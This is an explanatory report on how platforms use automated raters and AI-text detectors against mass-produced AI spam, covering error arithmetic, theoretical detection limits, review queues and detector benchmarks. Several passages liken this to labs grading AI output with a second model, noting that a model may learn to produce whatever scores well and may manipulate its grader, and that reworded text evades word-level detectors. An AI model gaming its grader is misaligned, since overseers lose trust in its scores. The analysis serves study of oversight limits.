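# What platform responses to mass-produced AI spam show about the limits of automated oversight

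## How platforms judge more material than people can read

Search engines, social networks, app stores, booksellers, journals and scientific conferences decide which outside material to show, sell or publish, and many receive far more than their staff can read. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted 630 million moderation decisions that eight large social media platforms reported to a public European Union database for the second half of 2025. That is about 3.4 million a day, excluding everything the platforms checked and let through. Work on this scale depends on automated raters, which are software that scores or sorts submissions in place of a person. They range from small classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) to large language models like the ones behind ChatGPT.

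Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, has increased the amount of material platforms must judge. Some of the added material is AI spam, which people generate in bulk, mainly to gain ranking, money or credit, and which has little value to its audience. A typical example is a site that publishes thousands of machine-written pages to attract search traffic.

Companies that build AI systems have a similar problem with their own models. An AI agent can write more code and text in a day than its supervisors can read, so developers use other software, often a second model, to grade or monitor the output. A model that learns from those grades may come to produce whatever scores well. Platforms use software in the same way, at large scale, to judge material that someone made to pass it. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) described an automation-first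 approach to spam that had already been running for years. The comparison is imperfect, because spammers are people who want money and a model in training is not, but platforms have had to run their automated raters against determined opponents for a long time.

### Where spam ends and useful work begins

Platforms can easily see when material is produced in bulk, but its purpose and value are harder to judge, and most disputes about AI spam start with those judgments. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) set out a policy against "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help users. The policy applies "no matter how it's created", so pages written by hand can break it too. In separate guidance, Google describes generative AI as useful for researching a topic or adding structure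 to original content.

People can mistake useful AI-assisted work for spam, as some did with the security reports sent to curl, a free program for transferring data over networks. During 2025 and early 2026 the project received many junk reports, often describing flaws that an AI had made up, and it shut down its bug bounty, a scheme that paid outsiders for finding security flaws. In *High-Quality Chaos*, curl's founder, Stenberg (2026), reported that from March 2026 the junk had stopped being a problem. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, almost all of them written with AI, and some 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI tools came into use. Readers still told him to ignore "the slop", meaning anything made with AI. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) answered that the reports were mostly accurate, if far too wordy, and that ignoring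 a real flaw because a machine had found it would leave curl's users exposed.

The opposite dispute concerns material that looks like spam but finds an audience. Li and Banks (2026) open *Defective, Amplified, Contested* with a one-minute AI video about a ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a richer one. The characters have human fingers, and one has an extra leg, yet the video has drawn 186.5 million views. In 516 Reddit posts and comments about "AI slop", they found users arguing over which AI content deserved the name. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) defend some of this material in *Why Slop Matters*, arguing that it supplies niche content nobody could afford to make by hand and that critics once dismissed kitsch in much the same terms. View counts do not settle the dispute, because a recommendation system promoted the video and bots can inflate engagement. The companies also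 differ. YouTube's chief executive has named managing AI slop a priority for 2026, while a Facebook vice-president has said that Facebook treats it like anything a person made.

### From submission to appeal

Whatever a platform's rules are, it usually applies them through the same steps. An automated rater scores each submitted item, and the platform acts on those that score above a threshold it has chosen. In Google's teaching material on spam filters, a score of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 means a 75% likelihood of spam. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that makes the prediction and a second system that deletes the item, demotes it or sends it to human reviewers, whose verdicts then serve as training data for the model.

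People review only some of the cases. Meta found that its reviewers were spending too much time on minor or plainly harmless posts, so it now has them review the potentially most harmful ones first. Spam seldom endangers anyone, so it presumably waits longer than most. Large language models could read posts more closely than older classifiers, but Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, note that running one on every post is often too slow and expensive for a large platform, so platforms tend to reserve them for ambiguous cases that smaller, faster models handle badly. It is hard to establish how many decisions involve no person. Trujillo and colleagues review earlier studies which found that X, Facebook and Instagram disclosed heavy use of fully automated moderation in one kind of official report, but that their entries in the EU database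 contradicted this.

If the item fails, the platform removes it, reduces its visibility, withholds payment, or suspends the account. The last step is appeal. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announced a gradual move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever new models outperform the existing systems, but left the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts to people.

Appeals give outsiders a rare view of moderation errors. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025.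 Because people appeal the decisions they think are wrong, neither figure is an error rate for moderation as a whole, let alone for spam. Appeals are a weak check on account suspensions because, in the vast majority of these cases, platforms cannot or will not hand over the content that an independent review would need, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report May 2026* (2026).

### Counting a rater's mistakes

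Suppose a platform receives 100 items, 20 of them AI spam, and its rater flags 24. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI spam | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Legitimate | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Recall is the share of offending items that the rater catches, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that it wrongly flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are offending, here 16 of 24, or about 67%. A rater with a 10% false positive rate can therefore be wrong on a third of the items it flags, and that share rises as spam becomes rarer among submissions.

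Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases another. If the platform raises it until the rater flags only 12 items, 11 of them spam, precision rises to 92% but recall falls to 55%. Google notes that improving precision often worsens recall, and vice versa, and that the right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Meta publicly made such a choice in January 2025. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) quotes a statement in which Mark Zuckerberg said Meta's filters would need "much higher confidence before taking down content", and that for less severe violations the company would wait for someone to report a problem.

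All of these figures assume a ground truth, meaning that someone knows, independently of the rater, which items are really offending. The table takes it as given which 20 items are spam, but nobody knows this on a live platform, and asking experts may not help much. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) had three professional copy-editors judge whether each of the same 45 news articles and 10 short answers was slop. The three pairs of editors scored −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa runs low when one answer is much more common than the other, but a measure that allows for this still reached only 0.07 to 0.21. The editors agreed far better on which passages were at fault, so they could point to the same bad sentences and still disagree about whether the whole text was slop.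 Slop is a vaguer category than AI spam, but a rater that has to score "little value to its audience" faces the same problem.

### Cheap to make, expensive to check

Careful reading also costs money. Shaib and colleagues paid their editors $35–45 an hour to mark up articles averaging 871 words. Each article took 10 to 15 minutes, so it cost roughly $6 to $11. A moderator would cost less, because a yes-or-no verdict takes less time than marking up faults in detail, but would still not be free. By contrast, Kommers and colleagues put the cost of producing such content at close to zero.

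Generative AI changed that gap. Anyone who wanted to swamp a journal or a search engine with plausible articles used to have to write them, copy them or pay a writer, and that effort kept numbers down without any work by the recipient. AI removed most of the effort of producing articles but not the effort of judging them. Fluent writing used to be some evidence that a competent person had spent time on an article. It no longer is, so the reader has to read further to find out whether the article has any substance.

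Better AI output still leaves people with more material than they can review. In May 2026 curl received an analysis of its code by Mythos, an Anthropic model, listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg and his colleagues spent hours on the list and found one vulnerability of low severity, one ordinary bug and three false alarms. Good reports from outsiders, which now arrive more than once a day, create even more work because each real flaw needs a patch and a public advisory. Stenberg said that working through them took up almost all his days.

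### Four questions about a submission

Fully judging an item's quality takes so much work that platforms often ask a different question. They can ask four questions about an item, each of which requires different evidence.

A platform can try to find out who or what made an item. An AI-text detector is a classifier that estimates from the wording alone whether a language model wrote a text. Watermarks and signed records of a file's history depend on signals that the generating tool left behind, and a disclosure rule depends on submitters telling the truth. Even if the platform identifies the source correctly, it still has to judge whether the item has value, as the two generations of curl reports show.

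Judging an item's quality comes closest to what an audience cares about, but software can't measure quality directly. It has to score proxies, measurable features that diverge from the quality they stand in for. For example, Shaib and colleagues cite work showing that reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training, give too much weight to length, structure and jargon.

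A platform can also judge an account by its behaviour instead of its content, looking at how much it uploads, when it uploads, and where its money comes from. Meta says its newer systems recognise impersonators partly by their posting patterns, and credits those systems with an 80% fall in user reports of high-profile impersonation. The weakness of this approach is that an unusually active honest user can look like a spammer.

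Platforms can also judge an item by whether its submitter can take responsibility for it. A named author who must defend a paper, or a security researcher who must demonstrate a flaw, does part of the checking and has something to lose.

Before ending its bounty, curl tried several of these in turn, according to the Linux news site LWN's report on a talk by Stenberg. A form asking reporters whether they had used AI got honest answers for three or four reports. Banning accounts failed because a banned reporter could open another. Public shaming, which held people accountable for what they had sent, helped somewhat but did not stop the spam. Reported results of automated judgement vary widely across detectors, search engines, music services and conferences, and much of the variation comes from which of the four questions each system was used to answer.

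### What the platforms' rules say

Most social media platforms applied their existing rules to AI-generated content. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, searched the public pages of 40 popular platforms between April and June 2025 and sorted what they found by type of rule. Twenty-seven platforms described how they govern AI-generated content. Twenty-five said that their existing rules on matters such as spam, impersonation and hateful content cover it; the other 15 didn't say so, though their rules still apply. Eighteen had rules or practices for disclosing or labelling AI content. Six limited what people could earn from it, and only five restricted posting or sharing it beyond their general rules.

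Enforcement changed even less. Platforms described the usual penalties and mix of automated detection, human review and user reports. Thirteen platforms said they attach AI labels automatically, but Gao and colleagues found only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people contest a label wrongly put on human work. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and Yelp, a review site, banned AI-written contributions. But Yelp, like the publishing platform Medium, relied more on ranking such material lower in its recommendations than on finding and removing all of it. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a practical response to unreliable detection of AI text.

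Their study covers companies' written rules, which may differ from what their systems did, and those rules have since changed. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Can the apps stop AI slop?* that by August 2026 Snapchat had announced it would stop recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed, YouTube had limited payments for AI-made copies of other creators' work, and LinkedIn was letting users report AI slop in comments. Several of the newer measures leave the item online but reduce its reach or income.

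## What arithmetic and theory say about detection at scale

A rater's precision depends on both the rater and the base rate, which is the share of offending items among everything submitted. As the base rate rises, the same rater's flags can go from about half right to almost all right.

### Base rates

Suppose a platform receives one million items a day and runs a rater with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate. If 1% of the items are spam, the rater catches 9,900 of the 10,000 spam items. It also flags 9,900 of the 990,000 legitimate items, so half of its flags are wrong. If 44% of the items are spam, about 98.7% of the same rater's flags are correct.

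| Base rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,900 | 990 | 90.9% |
| 44% | 1% | 435,600 | 5,600 | 98.7% |
| 44% | 0.1% | 435,600 | 560 | 99.9% |

With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, precision is br / (br + (1 − b)f). When spam is rare, f matters far more than r. In the 1% case, cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% raises precision from 50% to 91%, whereas perfect recall would raise it only to 50.3%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) likewise concluded that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit the usefulness of software that detects network intrusions.

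A low base rate can change which detector is the better choice. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-made images at a base rate of 1%. A single detector had a precision of 57%, while an ensemble, which combines the scores of several detectors, had a precision of only 13% because its false positive rate was 9.4 times as high. Base rates also affect what a score means. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that a label such as "98% AI-generated" may not be a probability, and that even a well-calibrated probability holds only for a population with the base rate assumed in calibration.

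The best current AI-text detectors have false positive rates far below 1%. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested general-purpose models and commercial detectors on 24 public datasets. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, about 0.01%. The commercial detector Pangram 4.1 caught the same share and flagged no human texts. With a 0.01% false positive rate, a platform that receives a million texts a day, 1% of them AI-written, would get about 100 false flags and 9,700 correct ones. However, Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 news articles that were published after the models' release and that Pangram judged human, though some of those articles may have been AI-written. If all those flags were false, the same rate would give the platform about 5,000 false flags a day, and only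 66% of its flags would be correct.

These are error rates for identifying AI text. A platform that uses such a detector to find spam will make many more mistakes, because it will also flag legitimate items written with AI. Suppose a tenth of the 990,000 legitimate items were written that way. A detector with 97% recall would flag about 96,000 of them, ten times the number of spam items it caught. Improving the detector would not prevent these mistakes, because the flagged items were in fact written with AI.

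### Many attempts

Spammers can keep submitting the same kind of material. If each item has a 2% chance of getting past the rater, the chance that at least one of 100 items gets through is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. With only 35 items, the chance is about 50%. The rater raises the spammer's costs, since publishing one item takes 50 attempts on average, but that deters few people when an attempt costs almost nothing. The harm from a single success depends on the platform, since a fraudulent app can empty bank accounts while one more junk article in a search index does little damage.

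The calculation assumes that items are independent, so what happens to one does not change the odds for the next, but the odds can differ between items. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the general form, in which item i has its own chance of success p_i and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). If the chances vary but still average 2%, the result is slightly above 87%.

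Shared causes of failure matter much more. Suppose a rater recognises nine in ten spam campaigns and blocks every item in them, but each item in the tenth has a 20% chance of getting through. The average item still has a 2% chance, but only about 10% of 100-item campaigns get anything through, and those get about 20 items through each. Correlated failures therefore make breaches rarer but larger. The assumption also fails if the platform bans an account after its first offence, which cuts the series short, or if the submitter learns from each result, which improves the odds for later items.

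The same problem makes adding a second rater less effective. If two raters each miss 2% of spam independently, both miss only 0.04%. But *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that two detectors, Pangram and Binoculars, tended to flag the same AI texts, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.56 across benchmarks. At those correlations, two raters that each miss 2% would both miss between 0.4% and 1.1%, or 10 to 28 times the rate for independent raters. In the samples scored by Pangram's newer version, however, the study found no human-written page that both detectors wrongly flagged. Requiring two detectors to agree may therefore protect honest writers more than adding a second detector helps to catch spam.

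An honest user's chance of being falsely flagged also grows with each post. With a 1% false positive rate, someone who posts 100 legitimate items has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found this effect in real applications, where the false positive rate was higher per applicant than per essay because each applicant submits several essays. A platform that suspends accounts after one flag will eventually suspend nearly all of its busiest honest users, unless its rater never errs on legitimate work.

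### How far apart human and AI text can be

The calculations so far took error rates as given. A separate line of theory concerns how low those rates could go with the best possible detector. It models human and AI writing as two probability distributions over all possible texts. Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the distributions are. For any set of texts, such as those a detector would flag, the probability that an AI text falls in the set may differ from the probability that a human text does. TV is the largest such difference across all possible sets. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no text could come from both.

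It follows at once that no detector's recall can exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. AUROC equals the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their theorem is:

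AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The curve cannot rise above a line that starts at height TV and reaches 1 where the false positive rate is 1 − TV. The corner above that line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, and subtracting its area from 1 gives the bound.

With TV = 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. With TV = 0.5, it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. But a platform that can tolerate only 1% false positives would catch at most 21% of AI texts in the first case and 51% in the second. Catching 90% at that false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

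Sadasivan and colleagues expected the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text to shrink as language models got better at imitating people. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) restates the argument and concludes that detection falls to chance as the two distributions converge. The theorem is certain, but it does not prove the forecast that the distributions will converge. Nobody can compute TV directly for real text because there are far too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated it for GPT-2 models after collapsing the vocabulary into five groups, and found that it was smaller for larger models.

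Detector results now give better evidence, because a detector's recall minus its false positive rate is a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text. The results of Desai and colleagues therefore put TV at about 0.97 or more for the texts in their benchmarks. By late 2026, text straight from a model had not converged with human writing as feared, but text reworked to escape detection can be much closer to it.

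Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, raises a different difficulty that would remain even if AI models stopped improving. Human writing does not follow a single distribution, and some people may write much more like a machine than others do. If a share s of writers are within a distance d of AI text, a detector with recall r must have an average false positive rate of at least s × (r − d). In Garland's example, 10% of students are within 0.05 of AI text and the detector catches 80% of AI essays, so it must wrongly flag at least 7.5% of honest essays. If instead no individual writer may face a false positive rate above 1%, and the closest writer is at 0.05, recall cannot exceed 6%.

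Garland calls these values illustrative but plausible, partly because detectors in 2023 wrongly flagged most of a set of essays by non-native English speakers. That is weak support, since a better detector might not have flagged those essays. The newer results are also evidence against the 10% figure. If a tenth of the writers in Desai and colleagues' benchmarks had been that close to AI text, a detector with 97% recall would have flagged about 890 of the 9,687 human texts, but Carbon flagged one. Benchmarks may still include too few of the writers most at risk of being wrongly flagged.

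### Judging an account by many items

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) answers the pessimistic reading of the theorem by considering detectors that see many samples. The theorem's bound applies to a single observation, but a platform that suspects an account of being a bot can look at hundreds of its posts. As long as TV is above zero, the distance between collections of human and AI text approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows roughly with 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples the number.

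A weak detector can become accurate when a platform combines its results across many posts from the same account. Suppose a detector flags 30% of AI posts and 10% of human ones, which makes it nearly useless on a single post. Over 100 posts, an AI-run account collects about 30 flags and a human one about 10. If the platform acts against accounts with at least 20 flags, it catches about 99% of the AI accounts and wrongly accuses about 0.2% of the human ones. In an experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Longer texts help for the same reason, and *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) extends the theory with upper bounds that also depend on length.

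Judging an account by all its posts gives a platform more evidence than judging a single item. Some music and video services do this when they remove clusters of linked accounts. The advantage shrinks when the posts resemble one another, because a hundred variations on one template contain less evidence than a hundred unrelated posts. It disappears when a spammer uses a new account for every item, or when a journal receives a single manuscript from an unknown author. The platform or journal then needs other evidence, which it might get by questioning the author or from a watermark, which makes the distribution of AI output differ more from that of human work. Schnell notes that an examiner who bases each question on the last answer can distinguish AI from human authors better than any reader of a finished text.

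Pooling also needs a sound rule for when to stop. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Chen and Wang, 2024) treats the problem as a game. The algorithm starts with one unit of imaginary money and, as each new post arrives, bets that its detector score will differ from that of a randomly drawn human text. If the account scores like the human texts on average, the bets make no money on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The platform can therefore watch an account indefinitely and accuse it only when the money reaches 20, without the false positive rate rising above 5%. But the guarantee depends on the human texts used for comparison. An honest person whose style differs from theirs will also produce a steady difference in scores, and because the test is certain to detect such a difference eventually,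 it will in time accuse that person too.

### When the queue outgrows the reviewers

The rater with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate produces 19,800 flags a day at a 1% base rate. If each flag takes three minutes to review, one reviewer can handle 160 in an eight-hour day and 110 reviewers can handle 17,600, so the backlog grows by 2,200 a day. After 30 days it reaches 66,000, and a new case waits almost four days. After a year it is about 800,000, and the wait is more than six weeks. Working faster for a week only delays the growth. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the flags to 10,890 a day, which 69 reviewers could handle.

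*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proves a general result for institutions such as patent offices and journals. If the work arriving exceeds capacity on average, the backlog grows without limit. In Naito's model, if the workload grows by 30% a year and capacity stays fixed, doubling the staff postpones overload by 2.6 years, and a filter that permanently removes 95% of the work postpones it by 11.4 years. If the workload doubled every year, the same filter would postpone overload by only 4.3 years. To avoid overload, an institution has to slow the growth of what it admits, for example by capping submissions per person, or expand its capacity as fast as the workload grows. The model is not calibrated on any real institution, and steady exponential growth is a strong assumption. Junk reports to curl, for instance, stopped being a problem in March 2026.

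Large platforms use more sophisticated queues than a single line. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Gocmen and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook used queueing theory and simulation to plan the work of thousands of reviewers. According to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), that system ranks cases by predicted views, predicted severity and review time. Ranking does not add capacity, so when overload persists, the lowest-ranked cases, probably including ordinary spam, never reach a reviewer.

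### Goodhart's law

All these calculations treat the submitted material as fixed, but submitters respond to whatever a platform rewards. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that patterns in data tend to break down when someone starts using them for control. For raters, Goodhart's law means that a proxy stops tracking the quality it stands for once people gain by scoring well on it. Two different processes can cause this.

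Selecting items by score favors those whose scores overstate their quality, even when nobody is dishonest. Suppose an item's score is its true quality plus a random error, and both vary equally and follow a bell curve. An item that scores four points above average is then expected to be only two points better than average, because the highest scores go to items that are both good and lucky. Picking the top items still helps, but less than the scores suggest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality, a higher score among the top items can mean lower quality. A platform that promotes only the best-scoring handful out of millions of items is especially exposed, because the largest errors collect among the top scores.

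In the other process, submitters deliberately adapt by finding out what the rater scores highly and producing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of the programs that grade language models, draws this distinction. Even without manipulation, a grader may give higher scores to long answers because informative answers tend to be long, and selecting on its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. In the adversarial case, the system being graded manipulates the grader.

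If selection is the only problem, the platform can have people check a random sample of high-scoring items, measure how inflated the scores are and correct for it. Adaptation makes these measurements go out of date, because next month's spam will differ from the spam in the sample. It also means that a larger share of flags falls on honest users. If spammers' adaptation cuts recall from 99% to 50% in the million-item example at a 1% base rate, the rater still makes 9,900 false flags but only 5,000 correct ones, so precision drops from 50% to 34%.

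### Numbers that theory cannot supply

Every result above depends on numbers that the operators of a live platform do not know. Suppose a rater flags 1.98% of all items. The base rate could be 1%, with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate. But it could also be that 4% of items are spam and the rater misses about half of them while flagging no legitimate items, or that there is no spam and every flag is a mistake.

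Researchers can measure some of these numbers. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* measured false positives on essays from before the release of ChatGPT, when applicants could not have used it. The study could not estimate how many AI essays the detectors missed, because nobody knew which later applicants had used AI. Testing on old essays also shows only how a detector treats old writing. The method is less useful for spam in general, because people were producing spam long before language models.

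Checking a random sample by hand works in principle, but misses are rare. In the million-item example at a 1% base rate, the rater lets through 980,200 items, of which 100 are spam, so reviewers would have to read about 9,800 items to find one miss. At three minutes each, that would take about 490 hours, and the reviewers would still have to agree on which items were spam.

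## Controlled tests of AI-text detectors

Researchers can make their own test material so that they know which texts are AI-written. They collect texts that people wrote before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, have language models write counterparts, and count how often a detector labels each kind correctly. This gives reliable error rates for texts like those in the test, but the texts a platform receives may be very different.

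### How detectors work

An early method, still in use, scores how predictable a text is. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it. Models write by picking fairly probable words, so other models tend to give their output high probabilities too. The usual measure is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the word probabilities. If every word had a one-in-ten chance, the perplexity would be 10. The detector flags texts whose perplexity falls below a threshold. It needs no examples of AI writing, but it can also flag plain or formulaic human prose, which has low perplexity too. Newer versions such as Binoculars compare two models' ratings of the same text, so that an odd topic alone does not make a text look human.

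Other detectors learn from examples. Developers gather human texts, have language models write on the same topics, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. If the topics didn't match, the classifier might learn to tell topics apart instead of human and AI writing. The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero work this way and label a text as AI, mixed or human. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) describes a newer Pangram model that places a text on a five-step scale from fully human to fully AI-generated.

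A third kind of detector examines a text's structure rather than its wording, such as whether it states its plan and how it ends. A language model answers a fixed list of questions about each text, and a simple classifier learns which answers are typical of AI text.

### Two failures in 2023

OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) introduced a detector trained on paired human and AI texts. On a set of difficult English texts, it caught 26% of those written by AI and wrongly flagged 9% of those written by humans. At those rates, if one text in ten were AI-written, about three-quarters of the flags would be wrong. OpenAI warned that the detector was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and could give wrong results with high confidence on texts unlike its training data. The company withdrew it on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

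Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-generated. All seven flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of them.

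Liang and colleagues attributed the difference to predictable wording, since people writing in a second language tend to use a narrower vocabulary. When they had ChatGPT simplify the word choices in the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%. This test is imperfect because ChatGPT had partly rewritten those essays by then. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small. The two groups also differed in more than their native language.

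### Accuracy in newer tests

Later tests found far lower error rates, at least for commercial detectors. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, used 1,992 human passages: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four language models each wrote a counterpart to every passage. Jabarian and Imas, both at the University of Chicago, declared no conflicts of interest. Their main results use thresholds tuned on the same passages, which understates every detector's error rates, so the table below gives their results at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

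In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) built a set of 50,156 reviews of scientific papers, starting from 3,499 that people wrote in 2017 or earlier. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) used 642 abstracts of published papers, 306 of them from 2013–2015.

| Test material | Detector | False positive rate | Recall on fully AI-written texts |
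|---|---|---|---|
| Six everyday genres | Pangram | 0% | 97–99% |
| Six everyday genres | GPTZero | 0.7% | 97–99.8% |
| Six everyday genres | Originality.ai | 0.1% | 63–97% |
| Peer reviews | Pangram | 0% | 98% |
| Peer reviews | GPTZero | 1% | 96% |
| Abstracts, 2013–2015 | Pangram | 0% | 97% |
| Abstracts, 2013–2015 | GPTZero | 0% | 84% |

The ranges cover results for different language models. For example, Originality.ai caught 97% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's texts but only 63% of Claude Opus 4's. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and also ranked Pangram first, with an overall score of 0.982 against GPTZero's 0.909.

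A detector that flags none of n human texts in a test could still have a true false positive rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That upper limit is about 1% for the 306 abstracts and 0.15% for the 1,992 passages. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 200 human texts, which rules out only rates above about 1.5%. Emi puts Pangram's rate at 1 in 10,000, and confirming a rate that low would take about 30,000 human texts without an error. Saha and colleagues add that the detectors may have trained on the reviews used in the test, which are old and public, and that this would make them look more accurate than they are.

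Short texts are harder for detectors to classify. On restaurant reviews of under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas measured false positive rates of 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero. Platforms that screen comments or product reviews receive many texts of that length.

### Bias after 2023

Newer studies of non-native writers disagree, largely because they tested different detectors. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English writers and the versions corrected by native-speaking editors. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 open detectors ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for one that uses word predictability. If limited English were the main cause of false positives, professional editing should have lowered the rates. Editing lowered the rate from 17% to 8% for one trained classifier, but raised it from 25%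 to 32% for Fast-DetectGPT, which is based on predictability. One author works for the editing company, and the study covered no commercial detectors.

The 100% figure is probably due largely to default thresholds. Park and colleagues used each detector as supplied. One detector, which scores texts by log-likelihood, a measure of predictability, flagged 99.8% of the manuscripts. Saha and colleagues used old human reviews to set the threshold of a similar detector, which then flagged no human reviews in the test but caught fewer than half of the reviews written by newer models. Binoculars, the most lenient detector in Park and colleagues' test, caught about 22% of those reviews.

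Stowe and colleagues studied sixteen systems and still found that they label essays by English learners as AI more often, according to *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026). *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) cites contrary evidence that carefully developed detectors need not have this bias. *BAID* (2025), a bias benchmark, found disparities for dialect and informal English.

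Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested only OpenAI's 2019 detector for output from GPT-2, an early language model. It flagged 1.9% of posts from Reddit forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. In Jabarian and Imas's test, a detector of the same type flagged 95% of human passages. The gap is so wide that it probably reflects how the researchers set up the detectors.

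If a detector flags almost no human text in a test, its false positive rate cannot be much higher for one large group of writers in that test than for another. However, the tests in the table did not report separate results for non-native speakers.

### Structure instead of wording

*SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) tested structural detection on company blog posts, which businesses often publish to attract search traffic. The corpus starts with 2,250 posts from 268 company websites, all archived before ChatGPT's release. A language model wrote a brief from each post, and five models each wrote a new post from that brief: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. This produced 11,250 AI posts.

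Another model answered 203 questions about each post, 176 on structure and 27 on style. On a small sample, its answers agreed closely with those of two human annotators. Madler trained classifiers on the answers and tested them on 1,740 posts from 38 companies not in the training data. The scores below are macro-F1 out of 100, which combines precision and recall and gives human and AI posts equal weight.

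| Classifier uses | Unedited AI posts | Reworded AI posts |
|---|---|---|
| Words (ModernBERT, a small language model) | 100.0 | not tested |
| Structure only | 97.0 | 96.1 |
| Style only | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Structure and style | 98.0 | 97.3 |

Madler argues that word-level detectors become unreliable once someone rewords a text, citing earlier research in which one detector's recall fell from 70% to 5%. *SlopShape* shows that structure survives rewording. Each model reworded its own posts, changing 73% of all 13-word sequences while keeping nearly all the claims. The structural classifier then missed 18 of 1,450 AI posts, up from 9. *SlopShape* did not run word-level detectors on the reworded posts, so it does not show how far the recall of current ones would fall.

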